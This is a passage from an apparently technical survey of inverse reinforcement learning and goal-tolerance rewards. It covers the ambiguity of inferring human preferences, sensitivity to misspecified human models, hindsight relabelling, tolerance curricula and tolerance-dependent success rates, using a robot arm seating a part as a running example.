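where |Z| is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators covered and α is the share of time the new one spends outside them. With 100 pairs covered and α = 0.3, the declared bound has to be below 0.003, which is a demanding standard, although Kim and colleagues point out that rewards are also tiny on this scale.

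Requiring a reward to satisfy the constraints from every teacher can recover a skill that no single teacher has. If one person knows a shortcut through the east of a city and another person knows one through the west, the reward must make both of them look nearly as good as declared. Fitting one maximum entropy model to their pooled trips instead gives high reward to whatever people do often, including the long detours that each takes in the half of the city they don't know.

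Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden portals. In one test, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew one portal that no other demonstrator knew. The table shows how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short under the inferred reward, where 0 is best.

| Demonstrators | Pooled maximum entropy | Feasible set |
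|---|---|---|
| Increasing skill, 1 demonstrator | 0.594 | 0.428 |
| Increasing skill, 20 demonstrators | 0.330 | 0.002 |
| One portal each, 1 demonstrator | 0.564 | 0.389 |
| One portal each, 20 demonstrators | 0.550 | 0.043 |

The last two rows are the most interesting because nobody in that test was close to optimal. A similar test trained a small language model on five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The correct answer received a higher learned score than a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The pooled method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than chance.

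The constant reward satisfies every constraint here too. Kim and colleagues exclude it by choosing, from the feasible set, the reward that most separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline policy. Choosing the bounds ε_k is harder. If a bound is too small, the feasible set excludes the true reward, and if it is too large, the constraint has no effect. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them like any other setting. A bound is still an assumption about the person, though a weaker one than a full model of their mistakes.

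### Separating what people want from how they plan

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how much a learner could find out without such an assumption. They consider the best case, in which the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. They describe the person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skills and biases. The learner knows the person's policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

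Any reward will do, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three absurd pairs that fit every possible person:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner always outputs π.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do at that moment, and plans perfectly one step ahead.
- The person gets −1 for doing whatever they do, and reliably picks the worst action.

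A fourth problem is that even the correct pair of reward and planner has a reversed counterpart that predicts the same behaviour. In the counterpart, the reward has the opposite sign, and the planner reverses it back before planning. A user who wants parts seated and seats them well is therefore indistinguishable from one who hates seated parts but always plans for the outcome they like least. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, since the reversed pair predicts the same actions there as well.

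When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can generate π with one extra instruction, "run the planner on the reward", so no pair can be much simpler than π. But each of the absurd pairs takes only a few extra lines once π is available, so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing two signs also takes only a few lines, so a preference for simplicity can't separate a reward from its opposite.

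They also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to record the details of human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to include such facts and classify them as mistakes, not preferences. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a programming language in which the basic operations are short. The result about opposite rewards needs only the assumption about the language, and it is a serious problem even without the conjecture.

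People infer each other's goals every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as sensible behaviour, which nobody could have learned from behaviour alone. Even quite weak assumptions may help a lot. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to reject the hypothesis that the user hates seated parts, but not to identify which of the user's habits are mistakes.

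The alignment researcher Paul Christiano focuses on that last question in Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, the learner also has the complete human policy and unlimited computing power, and only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers the problem wide open. Accurately predicting an expert's actions is enough for a robot that only has to match the expert, but it is the wrong target for a robot that has to do better, because a perfect model of the expert reproduces the expert's mistakes. That robot also needs a model of mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair", to specify which parts of the behaviour to drop.

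Suppose a user taps the part twice before pressing it into place. The robot should keep the taps if they check that the far edge is under the lip, but leave them out and work faster if they're just a nervous habit. Even a model that predicts the taps perfectly can't determine which they are. Christiano accepts that simple models of mistakes work well enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, and seating a part is surely one of those. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

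Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, show how a model with the wrong goal can predict behaviour more accurately than one with the right goal. In their example, someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person loves boring jobs predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A learner that infers the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the job leads to it could easily be less accurate.

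They also ran the inference on a simulated person, Alice, who had nine days to do a tedious but worthwhile task and left it until the last day. One learner assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After she had relaxed for six days, it inferred with high confidence that she didn't care about the task. When she finally did it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. Another learner did better because its designers had anticipated procrastination. It allowed for the possibility that Alice overvalued the immediate future, and it never became confident that she didn't care.

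### How much harm a small error does

No model of a person will be exact, so it matters whether inference with a nearly correct model yields a nearly correct goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

The discouraging result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing an exact force. For any set of recordings and any assumed model, there is a possible person who acts almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by adding to the model a strong attraction to tiny intervals around the recorded actions, which applies only if the person has one particular reward. The intervals are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, yet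 they contain every recorded action. As Hong and colleagues say, a real person is unlikely to have biases that line up with the data like this.

The encouraging result puts a limit on the error. Let θ* be the person's true reward weights and θ̃ the ones the learner infers, and let KL stand for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model predicts the person's action probabilities exactly and grows as the prediction gets worse. Then, on average over sets of recordings,

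‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL(person, model at θ*).

With unlimited data, the learner picks the weights that fit the behaviour best, so θ̃ fits at least as well as θ*. It can't fit better than perfectly, so its advantage over θ* is at most the KL term. The theorem also assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the fit falls below its peak by at least c/2 times the squared distance from it. A small advantage in fit therefore means that θ̃ is close to θ*. Because the bound applies to the squared error, guaranteeing an error ten times smaller requires a KL term a hundred times smaller.

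The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that a single set of weights fits best, which rules out all the ambiguity described above. The second is log-concavity, which roughly means that as a reward rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a nine-square grid where this natural-sounding assumption fails, because a sensible person there goes up when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

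Experiments tested the bound in small grids where the learner had to infer one number, the reward for reaching the goal. The simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the learner's model of them.

The experiments carry more weight here than the formulas for particular biases. For a person whose discount factor is γ* when the learner assumes γ̃, Hong and colleagues bound the KL term by

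2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [ (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*) ],

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With the grids' five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. The divergence between someone who always makes the same choice and a model that guesses evenly among five actions is only 1.6. So the formula allows almost any error in a case where the observed errors were modest.

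#### The worst case

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure error differently. The ordinary distance between two rewards can be a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. R and 100R are far apart but rank all policies identically, while 0.01R and −0.01R are close together but rank them in opposite order. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance called STARC, which removes the parts of each reward that come from shaping and redistribution, scales both rewards to the same length, and takes half the remaining distance. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in reverse, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

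They call a model robust if *every* reward that the learner might infer is within some distance of the true one, for every possible true reward. By this standard the usual models do badly:

- *Errors in the observed policy.* No continuous model of behaviour, which includes the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, guarantees a distance below 1 when the observed policy is slightly off. If A is better than B by only 0.01, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A 50.25 per cent of the time. If B is better by 0.01, they pick A 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference.
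- *Errors in the discount factor.* If the person's discount factor differs at all from the assumed one, the models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.
- *Errors in the dynamics.* The same is true if the person faces different transition probabilities from those that the learner assumes.

In this analysis, by contrast, an error in β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

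In the hovering arm example, a tiny error in the discount factor can stop the robot from seating the part. The user seats the part, and a learner that assumes γ = 0.9 may return the strange reward that gives 9 for hovering, because that reward explains the user's behaviour perfectly. But if the user's real discount factor is 0.88 and the robot plans with that, hovering forever is worth 1.67 and seating the part only 1.08, so the robot stops above the slot and stays there. With a larger Φ, the same failure would occur at 0.899. Planning with 0.9 would avoid it in this case, but Skalse and Abate's result holds for any discount factor used to judge the reward, since the user's own reward could be the strange one.

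The two papers' results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward fits best, while Skalse and Abate build their failures from rewards that fit equally well, some of which stop being equivalent once the discount factor or the dynamics are slightly off. Hong and colleagues also average over recordings for the person's actual reward, while Skalse and Abate call a model fragile if a single pair of rewards is bad. Skalse and Abate point out that the distance between weights, which Hong and colleagues use, can be small even when opposite behaviour is optimal under the two rewards. They add that log-concavity is an opaque condition that nobody has shown to hold in ordinary cases.

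Which result applies depends mostly on how many rewards the learner considers. If it only has to decide which of two slots the user wants filled, with a reward of 1 for the right slot, then it considers no reward for hovering, and a small error in γ changes little. A learner that uses a flexible family of rewards to infer a person's general preferences is much closer to the worst case. Skalse and Abate agree that their results on the discount factor and the dynamics might not apply to a restricted family, provided that the family contains the true reward.

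### What the user could do, want and see

#### A user who could not do better

A choice shows a preference only among the options the person had. Suppose a user seats parts with a joystick too coarse to keep them off the casing, so all ten demonstrations scrape it. The learner wrongly assumes that a clean approach was available. Under that assumption, with β = 1, the user would scrape only 12 per cent of the time if scraping reduced their reward by 2, and 50 per cent of the time if they didn't mind it. After ten demonstrations, the odds are about 1.7 million to one that the user doesn't mind. With the correct set of options, scraping has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the ten demonstrations are no evidence either way.

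If a person can't take some action that the learner thinks they can, the learner may infer that they value avoiding it. Steinhardt and Evans give this as one of their main examples of a misspecified model. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020). According to Skalse and Abate's summary, the consequences were catastrophic in some cases.

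Hong and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with real users. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off to one side. A learner that assumes they are near-perfect pilots has reason to place the pad too close to where they crashed.

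Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the ten players and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then changed the learner's model step by step from a near-optimal pilot to this imitation, and the error in the inferred position shrank as the model became more human. This supports their argument that better models of people improve inference. However, the test was easy, because the unknown goal was a single number and the best model in the series was the same policy that generated the data.

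#### A goal that the learner does not consider

A learner that, like GRAIL, applies Bayes' rule to a list of goals can choose only from that list, and it can be very confident in a wrong choice. Suppose the learner considers only slots A and B, but the user is carrying the part to an inspection tray. At some point, the user has wasted 10 steps if the goal is A and 14 if it is B. A learner with β = 1 then gives A a probability of 0.98, because the path fits A slightly better than B, even though it fits neither.

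One safeguard is to estimate β together with the goal. A careful person is unlikely to waste ten steps, so the estimate of β falls and the learner becomes less confident about the goal. At β = 0.05, the probability of A is only 0.55. A low estimate of β suggests that either the user is careless or the list of possible goals is incomplete, and a robot can respond by asking the user instead of acting.

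However, the warning may come too late. The learner that misjudged Alice could also estimate how noisy her behaviour was, yet for days it assigned a high probability to her not caring about her task. Relaxing every day fit that hypothesis well, so there was no sign of a problem until she started work. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work in which a wrong model of a person's reward led to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

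Adding hypotheses reduces this risk but brings back the ambiguity. If a learner can represent "keep away from the coffee mug", "keep near the wall" and "prefer long curves", a single swerve around a mug is consistent with all three.

#### Information that the learner cannot see

A person may also know less or more than the learner assumes. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that turns out to be closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk, not a coffee.

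*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) covers demonstrators who act on information missing from the records. In its example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers that B is better and that doctors err 25 per cent of the time. Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors acted well, and ask how much hidden information this would require.

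Their method has two phases. It first fits an ordinary reward r̄(x, a) to the recorded observations x, and freezes it. It then gives each patient n a separate set of corrections z_n, which raise or lower the reward of particular actions in particular regions of the data:

r_n(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ_k κ(x, μ_k) z_{n,k,a}.

Here κ(x, μ_k) is close to 1 when x is near the centre μ_k of region k and falls to 0 farther away. The method searches for the smallest corrections that make the recorded actions look optimal, where total size is the sum of the absolute values of z_n. This total is the estimate of how much is missing.

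The results were sensible in simulated navigation tasks, where the researchers knew what they had hidden. The average size was 1.2 when one hidden fact decided whether the agent turned left or right, 1.1 when the same fact decided two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts decided the two turns. The corrections were concentrated around the places where the agent had to turn.

Benac and colleagues then hid different amounts of information in a chemotherapy simulator and in real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. Accuracy in the table is the share of treatment decisions that each method reproduces.

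| Data and what the learner sees | Ordinary method | With corrections | Size of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy, all but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy, time and two features | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
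| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

As expected, the sizes grow as the learner sees less, and adding features that hardly predict treatment barely changes them. The gains in accuracy mean less because the method is fitted to the same decisions that it then reproduces. In intensive care it uses 30 regions and four possible treatments, so it can adjust up to 120 numbers to fit the decisions in each patient's stay.

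Even with every recorded feature available, the intensive-care data needed corrections of size 5.63. The doctors may have seen things at the bedside that nobody wrote down, disagreed with one another, or made mistakes. Benac and colleagues get this number only by assuming that the doctors were near-optimal, and the records can't show whether that is true.

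## How a success tolerance turns a goal into a region

Even after a learner has found the right target, it needs a threshold for how close counts as reaching it. Because positions and angles vary continuously, a reward given only for an exact match would be 0 on every attempt.

### The tolerance reward

Engineers usually replace the exact match with a limit on distance:

R(s) = 1 if ‖s − s*‖ < ε, and 0 otherwise.

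Here ‖s − s*‖ is the distance between the state and the target. The states that earn 1 make up the goal region, which is an interval in one dimension, a disc in two and a ball in three. All of them are equally good under this reward. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the environment typically defines the tolerance, which in practice means the person who wrote the simulation chose it.

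Whoever sets the tolerance also has to choose what the distance covers. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a task called Push-T, in which a round tool pushes a T-shaped block into place on a square 512 pixels wide. An attempt succeeds if the position error is below 20 pixels and the block's angle is within 20 degrees. The position error combines the block's coordinates with the tool's. An attempt that places the block perfectly therefore fails if the tool ends up 25 pixels from its position in the goal image, even though a user who cares only about the block would call it a success.

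### The user's tolerance and the engineer's

The user's tolerance is the largest error at which the outcome is still useful. Suppose it is 1 mm for the part in the slot, because farther out the part rests on the lip instead of clicking down. The training tolerance determines which attempts earn a reward, and the test tolerance determines which ones the engineer reports as successes. If the engineer sets both to 5 mm, a robot that always stops 4 mm from the slot will have a reported success rate of 100 per cent even though it never seats the part.

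A training tolerance that differs from the user's can sometimes help. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses a simple learning method in which a policy imitates only the attempts that pass a success threshold. Using a threshold that differs from the evaluation objective can increase the policy's improvement, but if the two differ too much, it risks making the policy worse.

Suppose the robot tries two methods equally often. A slow placement lands within 5 mm of the slot 90 per cent of the time and within 1 mm only 10 per cent of the time. A quick shove lands within 5 mm 40 per cent of the time and within 1 mm 15 per cent of the time. With a tolerance of 50 mm, every attempt passes, so imitating the successes changes nothing. At 5 mm, slow placements make up 0.90/(0.90 + 0.40) = 69 per cent of the successes. At 1 mm, shoves make up 0.15/(0.10 + 0.15) = 60 per cent of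 them. If the user only needs 5 mm, the robot learns the worse method by imitating the successes at 1 mm, because they include more lucky shoves than slow placements. If the slot needs 1 mm, it learns the worse method by imitating the successes at 5 mm.

### Stopping at the edge

Suppose an attempt ends with a reward of 1 as soon as the part is less than 5 mm from its target. The arm starts with the part 45 mm away and moves it 1 mm per step, so it reaches the goal region after about 40 steps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted reward is 0.67, compared with 0.61 for a route that takes ten steps longer. The best policy therefore moves the part straight to the nearest point of the region, and the attempt ends there, about 5 mm from the target.

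The arm never practises the last few millimetres, because no attempt continues that far. If the finished robot also stops when it detects success, it will stop at the edge every time and seat nothing. If it keeps moving, it will act in states its training never covered.

A penalty for each step has the same effect as discounting. The navigation test in *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) meets both conditions for stopping at the edge of the goal region, because the agent loses 1 point for every step until it comes within 0.05 of the goal, and then the episode ends.

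The agent's step size also affects how close to the edge it stops. *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar navigation task, in which the agent can move up to 0.3 per step and the final tolerance is 0.05. One step can carry the agent from outside the region to any point inside, so it has no particular reason to stop at either the edge or the centre.

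If the robot stopped at random points spread evenly over the 5 mm region, the share of attempts that seated the part would be the share of the region within 1 mm of the target:

(1/5)^d, where d is the number of dimensions.

With a tolerance of 5 mm, the share of the region within 1 mm of the centre is 20 per cent in one dimension, 4 per cent in two and 0.8 per cent in three. In three dimensions, half of the region's volume lies within about 1 mm of its surface, so a robot whose stopping points were spread evenly through the region would usually stop much nearer the edge than the centre. Tilt adds further dimensions, which make the share near the centre smaller still.

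If the attempt continues after the part enters the region, with a reward of 1 for every step inside, the robot gains from moving the part from the edge to the centre only when its movements have random errors. If the part's position along one axis varies with a standard deviation of 2 mm, aiming 3 mm from the centre keeps the part inside the region 84 per cent of the time, and aiming at the centre keeps it inside 99 per cent of the time. Even when the robot aims at the centre, the part is within 1 mm of it only 38 per cent of the time, and a reward with a 5 mm tolerance gives the robot little reason to become steadier.

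Where a physical test of success is available, nobody has to choose ε. In one *PhysiCalWorld* task, which is to bounce a ball into a cup, an attempt succeeds only if the ball goes in and stays there. The cup's inner radius is 10 cm and the ball's radius is 4.9 cm, so their sizes allow an error of about 5 cm. For the slot, a sensor that detects the click would serve as the test.

### Estimating the target and the tolerance from demonstrations

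Without a sensor, the robot can try to estimate both s* and ε from where demonstrations end. Suppose the user seats five parts and the camera's measurements of their final positions have a standard deviation of 2 mm along one axis. The average of the five measurements has a standard error of

2/√5 ≈ 0.9 mm,

which is nearly the slot's whole tolerance. Reducing it to 0.2 mm would take 100 demonstrations.

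A constant offset doesn't average out. If the camera's calibration is wrong by 3 mm, all the measurements shift by 3 mm, and after 100 demonstrations the learner has a precise estimate of a point where no part will seat. To find the offset, someone has to check the camera against another measurement or let the robot try the inferred target and see whether the part clicks in.

The spread of the measurements is a poor guide to the tolerance. In this example, the spread comes from the camera, and a better camera would reduce it without changing the slot. Even if the measurements are exact, the spread only shows where the user chose to stop, and they may have been able to stop farther from the target and still succeed.

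The most favourable case is a user who stops anywhere within the tolerance with equal probability. Suppose the user drops parts into a tray whose centre the robot knows, and any distance up to h along one axis is acceptable. The largest of n deviations is below x with probability (x/h)^n, so its average is

h × n/(n + 1).

With five demonstrations, the largest deviation from the centre averages 0.83h, where h is the true tolerance. A learner that uses the largest deviation as its tolerance will therefore set it about 17 per cent too low on average, and can correct for this by multiplying by 6/5. With 20 demonstrations the average is 0.95h. If the learner doesn't know the centre and uses half the distance between the two most extreme positions, the average for five demonstrations is only 0.67h.

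The tolerance is harder to infer from a careful user. If the user aims for the centre and their deviations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of h/5, the largest deviation in five demonstrations is about 0.31h on average. Multiplying by the correction of 6/5 raises the estimate to 0.38h, which is still far too low because the correction assumes that the user makes full use of the tolerance. More demonstrations improve the estimate only slowly, since this user almost never goes near the limit.

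Finished demonstrations show only positions that are good enough, so the robot can't tell from them where the acceptable region ends. The learner had the same difficulty with the two shelves, where success examples didn't show how often the user had tried each one. To locate the boundary, the robot also needs examples of unacceptable positions, which it could get by placing parts progressively farther from the centre and asking the user when to stop. Otherwise it has to choose between a tolerance that rejects some good outcomes and one that may accept bad ones.

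### Learning from attempts that miss

A strict tolerance avoids false acceptances but makes rewards rare. Suppose an untrained arm leaves parts at random points in a cube 100 mm wide. A region with a radius of 5 mm fills about 1/1,900 of the cube, and one with a radius of 1 mm fills about 1/239,000. With the smaller region, the arm would need on average 125 times as many attempts to get its first reward, and until then it has nothing to learn from.

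Hindsight relabelling gets information from the failures. The policy takes the goal as an input, like the target state ω in an earlier section, and the robot stores each step of an attempt with the goal it was pursuing. Suppose it aims for the slot and leaves the part 12 mm to the left. The last step is a failure with the slot as its goal:

(s, a, s′, goal = slot, reward = 0).

The robot then stores a second copy with the place it reached as the goal:

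(s, a, s′, goal = s′, reward = 1).

Both records are correct, and the second shows how to put a part 12 mm to the left of the slot. From many such records, the policy can learn how its movements relate to positions in general, including those near the slot. The method also works at any tolerance, because the distance from s′ to itself is zero.

Relabelling is less useful when the robot's early attempts get nowhere near the real task. Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021), in *Wish You Were Here*, argue that in long tasks the robot may become good at reaching states close to where it starts without ever finishing the job. Their method, HinDRL, takes the relabelled goals from successful demonstrations instead of from the robot's own attempt:

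1. Put the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and store their final states in a separate database of goals.
2. Choose a goal from the database and let the robot attempt it.
3. If the simulator confirms that the task is complete, add the attempt's final state to the database.
4. Relabel every step of the attempt with states drawn from the demonstrations, giving a reward of 1 if the robot came within ε of the drawn state and 0 otherwise.
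5. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, while also training it to imitate the demonstrated actions. The weight on imitation falls as training continues.

The demonstrated states include intermediate stages of the task, such as grasping and lifting, so the robot can earn rewards for reaching these stages before it can complete the task. But it earns a reward only if it comes within ε of a demonstrated state, so the method needs a sensible value of ε.

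#### A tolerance from the demonstrator's movements

Davchev and colleagues calculate the tolerance from the demonstrations themselves. They take pairs of states that are m steps apart in the same demonstration, measure the distance between the two, and set

ε = μ + kσ,

where μ is the average of these distances, σ their standard deviation and k a chosen number. They used m = 5 for the two hardest tasks and m = 10 for the others. Since the policies run at ten steps a second, this corresponds to about half a second or one second of movement.

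Suppose the average distance is 4 mm, the standard deviation is 1 mm and k = 1, so ε = 5 mm. If the demonstrator moved twice as fast, the average would be 8 mm, the standard deviation 2 mm and the tolerance 10 mm, even though the slot is the same. The formula measures how far the demonstrator typically moves in a short time. This is reasonable for judging whether the robot has reached roughly the same stage, but it is unrelated to how much error the slot allows.

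Davchev and colleagues varied m on a task in which two arms bring the ends of two cables together and align them. With m = 1, learning was noticeably worse. People slow down at the delicate stages, which produces many nearly identical states and a very small average distance, so some states that should have counted as successes earned no reward. With a large m, the tolerance was wide enough to reward many false positives, which slowed learning and could lead to a worse final policy.

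In these experiments, the wide tolerance affected only the relabelled goals. The environment's own test still determined the reward for the last step of each original attempt, so what counted as finishing the task did not change. It would change for a robot that used the same ε as its only test of success.

HinDRL converts each state into a short list of numbers and applies ε to the distances between those lists, so the distances are not literally in millimetres. Davchev and colleagues designed one encoding by hand, with entries for the gap between the two cable ends, whether each gripper is holding its cable, and, for insertion, how far the plug is from the bottom of the socket. They also trained encodings automatically. Using one trained to match corresponding moments in different demonstrations, a simple classifier identified how far a new demonstration had progressed with 79 per cent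 accuracy, compared with 64 per cent for an encoding trained only to reconstruct its input.

On insertion, the best learned encoding did much worse than the hand-designed one. Davchev and colleagues suspect this is because the hand-designed one contains information about contact. A plug just outside a socket is close in space to a plug just inside it. If the encoding also puts them close together, any ε large enough to count the inserted plug as a success risks counting the one outside as a success too.

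#### Many final states instead of one

A single target with a tolerance around it describes an inserted plug poorly. As Davchev and colleagues point out, a state can be within ε of the target configuration and still be a failed insertion. Many different final states are also successful, because the arms can hold the joined cables in different positions. A ball around one of these states that was large enough to include the others would also include many failures.

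The database instead describes the goal through examples of successful states. On the insertion task, the version that kept adding new successes learned faster and performed better than versions that used a single target or only the demonstrators' final states. Adding successes is safe only because the simulator correctly determines which attempts succeeded. If a success classifier replaced it, every failed attempt it accepted would enter the database and become a target for later attempts.

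The table gives success rates in simulation, averaged over 12 training runs. DPGfD is the same kind of reinforcement learning from demonstrations, but without relabelling. HER relabels using later states from the robot's own attempt.

| Task | Behavioural cloning | DPGfD | HER | HinDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the cable ends together | 88.9% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| Bring them together and align them | 57.9% | 83.5% | 23.3% | 90.8% |
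| Insert a 3.5 mm plug into its socket | 16.1% | 4.3% | 18.4% | 78.9% |

These results test the choice of goals, not the tolerance. HER and HinDRL used the same encoding and rewards but were trained to reach different states. The insertion results used 55 demonstrations. HinDRL succeeded 32 per cent of the time with ten demonstrations and 13 per cent with one, although the results with one varied widely between runs. DPGfD and HER never succeeded with ten or fewer.

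DPGfD's results also show that insertion is much harder than getting close. It brought the plug and socket within the required distance and angle in 84 per cent of attempts, but completed the insertion in only 4 per cent.

### Tightening the tolerance during training

Engineers can also start with a large ε and reduce it as the robot improves. Such a sequence of increasingly hard training tasks is called a curriculum. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Reaching using Continuous Curriculum Learning* (2020) applied one to a UR5e robot arm that had to reach randomly placed targets, using a "cooling function" to set ε according to the stage of training. The curriculum sped up learning and improved final performance with both the 0-or-1 reward and a reward that also gave partial credit along the way.

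For example, a tolerance that starts at 50 mm and shrinks by 10 per cent at each stage falls below 1 mm after 38 stages. Shrinking the tolerance also reduces edge-stopping, because the edge moves inwards and the arm has to practise more of the final approach at each stage. But the arm will still learn to stop at the edge of the final tolerance, which is 5 mm from the goal if that tolerance is 5 mm.

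A fixed schedule can tighten the tolerance faster than the robot learns. *Hybrid Action Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Architecture Search* (2025) instead adjusts the tolerance based on results. The method designs quantum circuits, and a circuit succeeds if its energy is within the tolerance of a theoretical lower bound, which no circuit can reach. After a certain number of successes, the method tightens the tolerance slightly. At regular intervals, it also resets the tolerance to the gap between the lower bound and the best energy found so far, plus a small margin. This reset loosens the tolerance if the earlier steps made it too strict.

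#### Choosing positions and tolerances together

Klink and colleagues let the curriculum set the goal's position as well as its tolerance. Their agent moves around a square area with walls in the middle. The tolerance ranges from 0.05 to 18, and at 18 nearly every position counts as success. The final test uses only a tolerance of 0.05.

The CURROT method keeps a collection of training tasks and moves them towards the strict test tasks only as far as the agent's estimated performance allows. A second method, GRADIENT, follows a fixed path from the easy tasks to the strict ones and adjusts only how fast it moves along that path. The difference matters because some of the goals lie inside walls. An agent can come within 3 units of a point that is 2 units inside a wall, but never within 0.05. As GRADIENT lowered the tolerance, more of its tasks became impossible and learning slowed. CURROT kept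 a loose tolerance for those goals and tightened it for the others.

CURROT had the highest success rate of the curricula tested. The only agent that did better had trained exclusively on strict goals that were possible to reach, which requires knowing in advance which goals are reachable. Several competing methods were still training agents with loose tolerances at the end of training. Klink and colleagues found that letting the curriculum vary the tolerance helped CURROT but made those methods worse, because it gave them many easy tasks that were not in the final test.

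They also combined hindsight relabelling with different ways of choosing the tolerance. Relabelling greatly improved an agent that trained only at a tolerance of 0.05, helped less when the tolerances were random, and made no difference to CURROT's final success rate. A likely reason is that relabelling and loose tolerances both supply early successes, so an agent that already has one gains less from the other.

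#### Checking that the tolerance works

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) describes two ways thresholds failed in the training of a simulated humanoid. In the first, the threshold was impossible to meet. The robot had to keep a foot in the air for 50 per cent of each swing, but the reference motion it was learning from reached only about 30 per cent at the half-size movements used at that stage. The proposed check is to replay the reference motion before training and measure its score. If the score meets the threshold, at least one policy can pass. For the slot, this would mean replaying the user's demonstration and checking whether it ends within ε.

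In the second, the threshold was too easy. The training program was supposed to raise the difficulty only when the robot was ready, but it raised it seven times and never withheld an increase. The increases came 41 to 44 training rounds apart, and the program had a built-in minimum wait of about 42, so a timer that ignored the robot's performance would have produced the same sequence. A test that always gives the same result has zero entropy, so it carries no information about the robot's skill. The paper recommends counting how often the program withholds an increase and distrusting any curriculum in which it never does.

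The same count is useful for a tolerance. If every attempt passes at 5 mm, the pass rate doesn't show whether the robot is getting closer to 1 mm.

### Success rates at every tolerance

A reported success rate depends on the test tolerance, and changing the tolerance can reverse the ranking of two robots. Suppose robot A always stops 4 mm from the target, and robot B stops 0.5 mm away half the time and 20 mm away the other half. At a tolerance of 5 mm, A succeeds in every attempt and B succeeds in half. At 1 mm, A never succeeds and B still succeeds in half.

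A curve of success rate against tolerance shows, at each tolerance ε, the share of attempts whose final error is below ε, so users can read off the success rate at the tolerance their task requires. The curve can also reveal whether the robot has learned to stop just inside the edge of the goal region. If it has learned to do this with a 5 mm region, the curve stays near zero and then rises steeply just below 5 mm.

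Luo, He and colleagues plot such curves for two simulated tasks. In one, an arm hits a puck so that it slides to a chosen spot, and in the other, a two-jointed arm moves to a chosen pose. The robot plans using a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see after each action, and searches for the actions whose predicted result is most similar to an image of the goal. This search uses no tolerance, so a closer match is always better. The researchers apply ε only when they score the result.

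Their method first gives the world model a short clip of the robot interacting with the objects, from which it can infer hidden properties such as friction. This raised the success rate from 26.7 to 56.0 per cent for the puck, with a tolerance of 3 cm, and from 52.0 to 61.3 per cent for the arm, with a tolerance of 10 degrees at each joint. The curves also show an improvement over the original model on both tasks, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on those particular tolerances.

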